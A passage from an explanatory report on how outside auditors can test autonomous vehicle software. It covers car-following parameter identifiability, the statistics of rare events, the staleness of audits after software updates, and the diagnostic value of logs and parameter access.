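Changes in the speed of the car ahead usually help reveal a controller's settings, but not always. Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021), in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, searched for settings that differ as much as possible yet produce the same driving. They found a pair in which k₁ was 1 in one car and 0.001 in the other, with τ at 2.24 seconds and k₂ at 0.447 in both. The two simulated cars moved identically behind a car whose speed kept changing. The gap started at exactly τ × speed, and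 because k₂ equals 1/τ in this pair, the reaction to speed differences kept it there. The first bracket therefore stayed at zero, and k₁, which multiplies it, had no effect.

The difference appears as soon as a third car cuts in. Suppose it matches the follower's speed but leaves the gap 5 metres too short. The car with k₁ = 1 brakes at 5 m/s², and the car with k₁ = 0.001 brakes at 0.005 m/s². Hours of film of ordinary following might not reveal the setting that matters most in an emergency. Staged tests are valuable partly because they create the disturbance that makes the two cars behave differently.

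Wang and colleagues examined four common models and found that, with realistic measurement error, an observer could not reliably recover the settings of any of them. A real car may not follow any of the four.

Autoware's cut-in tests alone could easily mislead an auditor. In all 108 runs, Autoware's average braking was between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s², although the braking required ranged from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s². An auditor who saw only these results might infer that the software always brakes at about 2 m/s², but its average braking in the lane-encroachment tests ranged from 0.65 to 2.67 m/s².

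A company's claims about its cars are easier to refute from outside than to confirm. If a company says its cars never choose to follow closer than 2 seconds, one clear recording of a car settling at 1.2 seconds refutes the claim, but a thousand recordings at 2.5 seconds do not confirm it, because a car with a 1-second minimum might also drive that way in light traffic. Claims about the controller's weights are even harder to confirm, because only the ratios between weights affect the driving, and even doubling one weight may not change how the car drives.

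To refute a claim about how a car drives, an auditor has to rule out measurement error and show that no other car had just cut in. The claim also has to be precise. No recording could refute, for example, Waymo's statement that it wants its cars to be "confidently assertive".

### Rare events and new software

An auditor would need about a million miles without a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car crashes no more often than Michigan's human drivers. One car driving 100 miles a day would take 27 years to cover that distance.

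Broken rules can be just as hard to catch if the situations they apply to seldom arise. If a car illegally passes one stopped school bus in a hundred, an auditor who watches 50 encounters has a 60 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The auditor would have to watch about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a violation. A staged test has a large advantage here, because the auditor can hire a bus and create the encounters instead of waiting for them.

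Estimates of rare events based on common ones depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how far the acceleration of human-driven and automated cars departed from a model's predictions. A bell curve underestimated the frequency of departures larger than five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000 on average, while a curve with a thicker tail came close to the observed frequency.

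The factor partly reflects a poor prediction of the spread. With the constants that Chen and colleagues fitted to Waymo's data, the true spread is about twice the predicted one, and about 3 per cent of moments lie beyond five predicted standard deviations. A bell curve with the correct spread would have been much less wrong. The constants also varied widely between datasets, so an auditor cannot safely apply an estimate of rare behaviour from one road or fleet to another.

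Software can change before an audit is published. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, had already reported the two-part assessment's Autoware crash rate and Tesla version in May 2025, so the results were at least 17 months old when that assessment appeared in October 2026. By then, Autoware's developers had fixed the roundabout fault that the tests uncovered.

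An audit result applies only to the software version tested, and a later version can perform worse. Waymo's cars began driving past school buses after an update to how they predicted other road users' intentions. An auditor would have to repeat the important tests after each major release, and vary them so that a company could not tune its software to a known list. The Michigan laps provide this variation by randomising the traffic each time.

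### What logs and parameters would add

Many of the questions that an outside audit leaves open concern the cause of a failure. A log of what the software detected, predicted and chose could answer them. For a car that fails to give way to an ambulance, the log might show any of the following:

| Entry in the log | Where the fault probably is |
|---|---|
| No vehicle detected | Perception |
| Ambulance labelled as a van | Classification |
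| Correct label, but no duty to give way | Missing rule |
| Duty recognised, but another aim scored higher | Weight or priority |
| Plan to stop, but the car stopped too late | Prediction, braking or control |

All five cars could look the same on film. With logs from the 20 research systems, Jian and colleagues could have checked their explanation directly. Uber's logs let investigators distinguish the failure to classify Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian from the one-second delay before braking. The Michigan researchers could trace Autoware's stop on a green light to its prediction software because the project publishes its code and documents the limitation in its manual.

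Access to parameters would let an auditor change one number, repeat the encounter and measure the effect of the change. This would show whether a margin that looks right in a file actually affects how the vehicle drives. Access is less useful for an end-to-end system, which may have no separate number for giving way, but the auditor could still test such a system by changing one feature of the scene at a time.

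A company can allow outside audits without publishing its code. It could run scenarios chosen by the auditor on its current software and give the auditor a record of the car's movements and the relevant log entries. The auditor would have to trust that the company had run the same software that its cars use, but could check by staging a few of the scenarios on a track with a car from the fleet.
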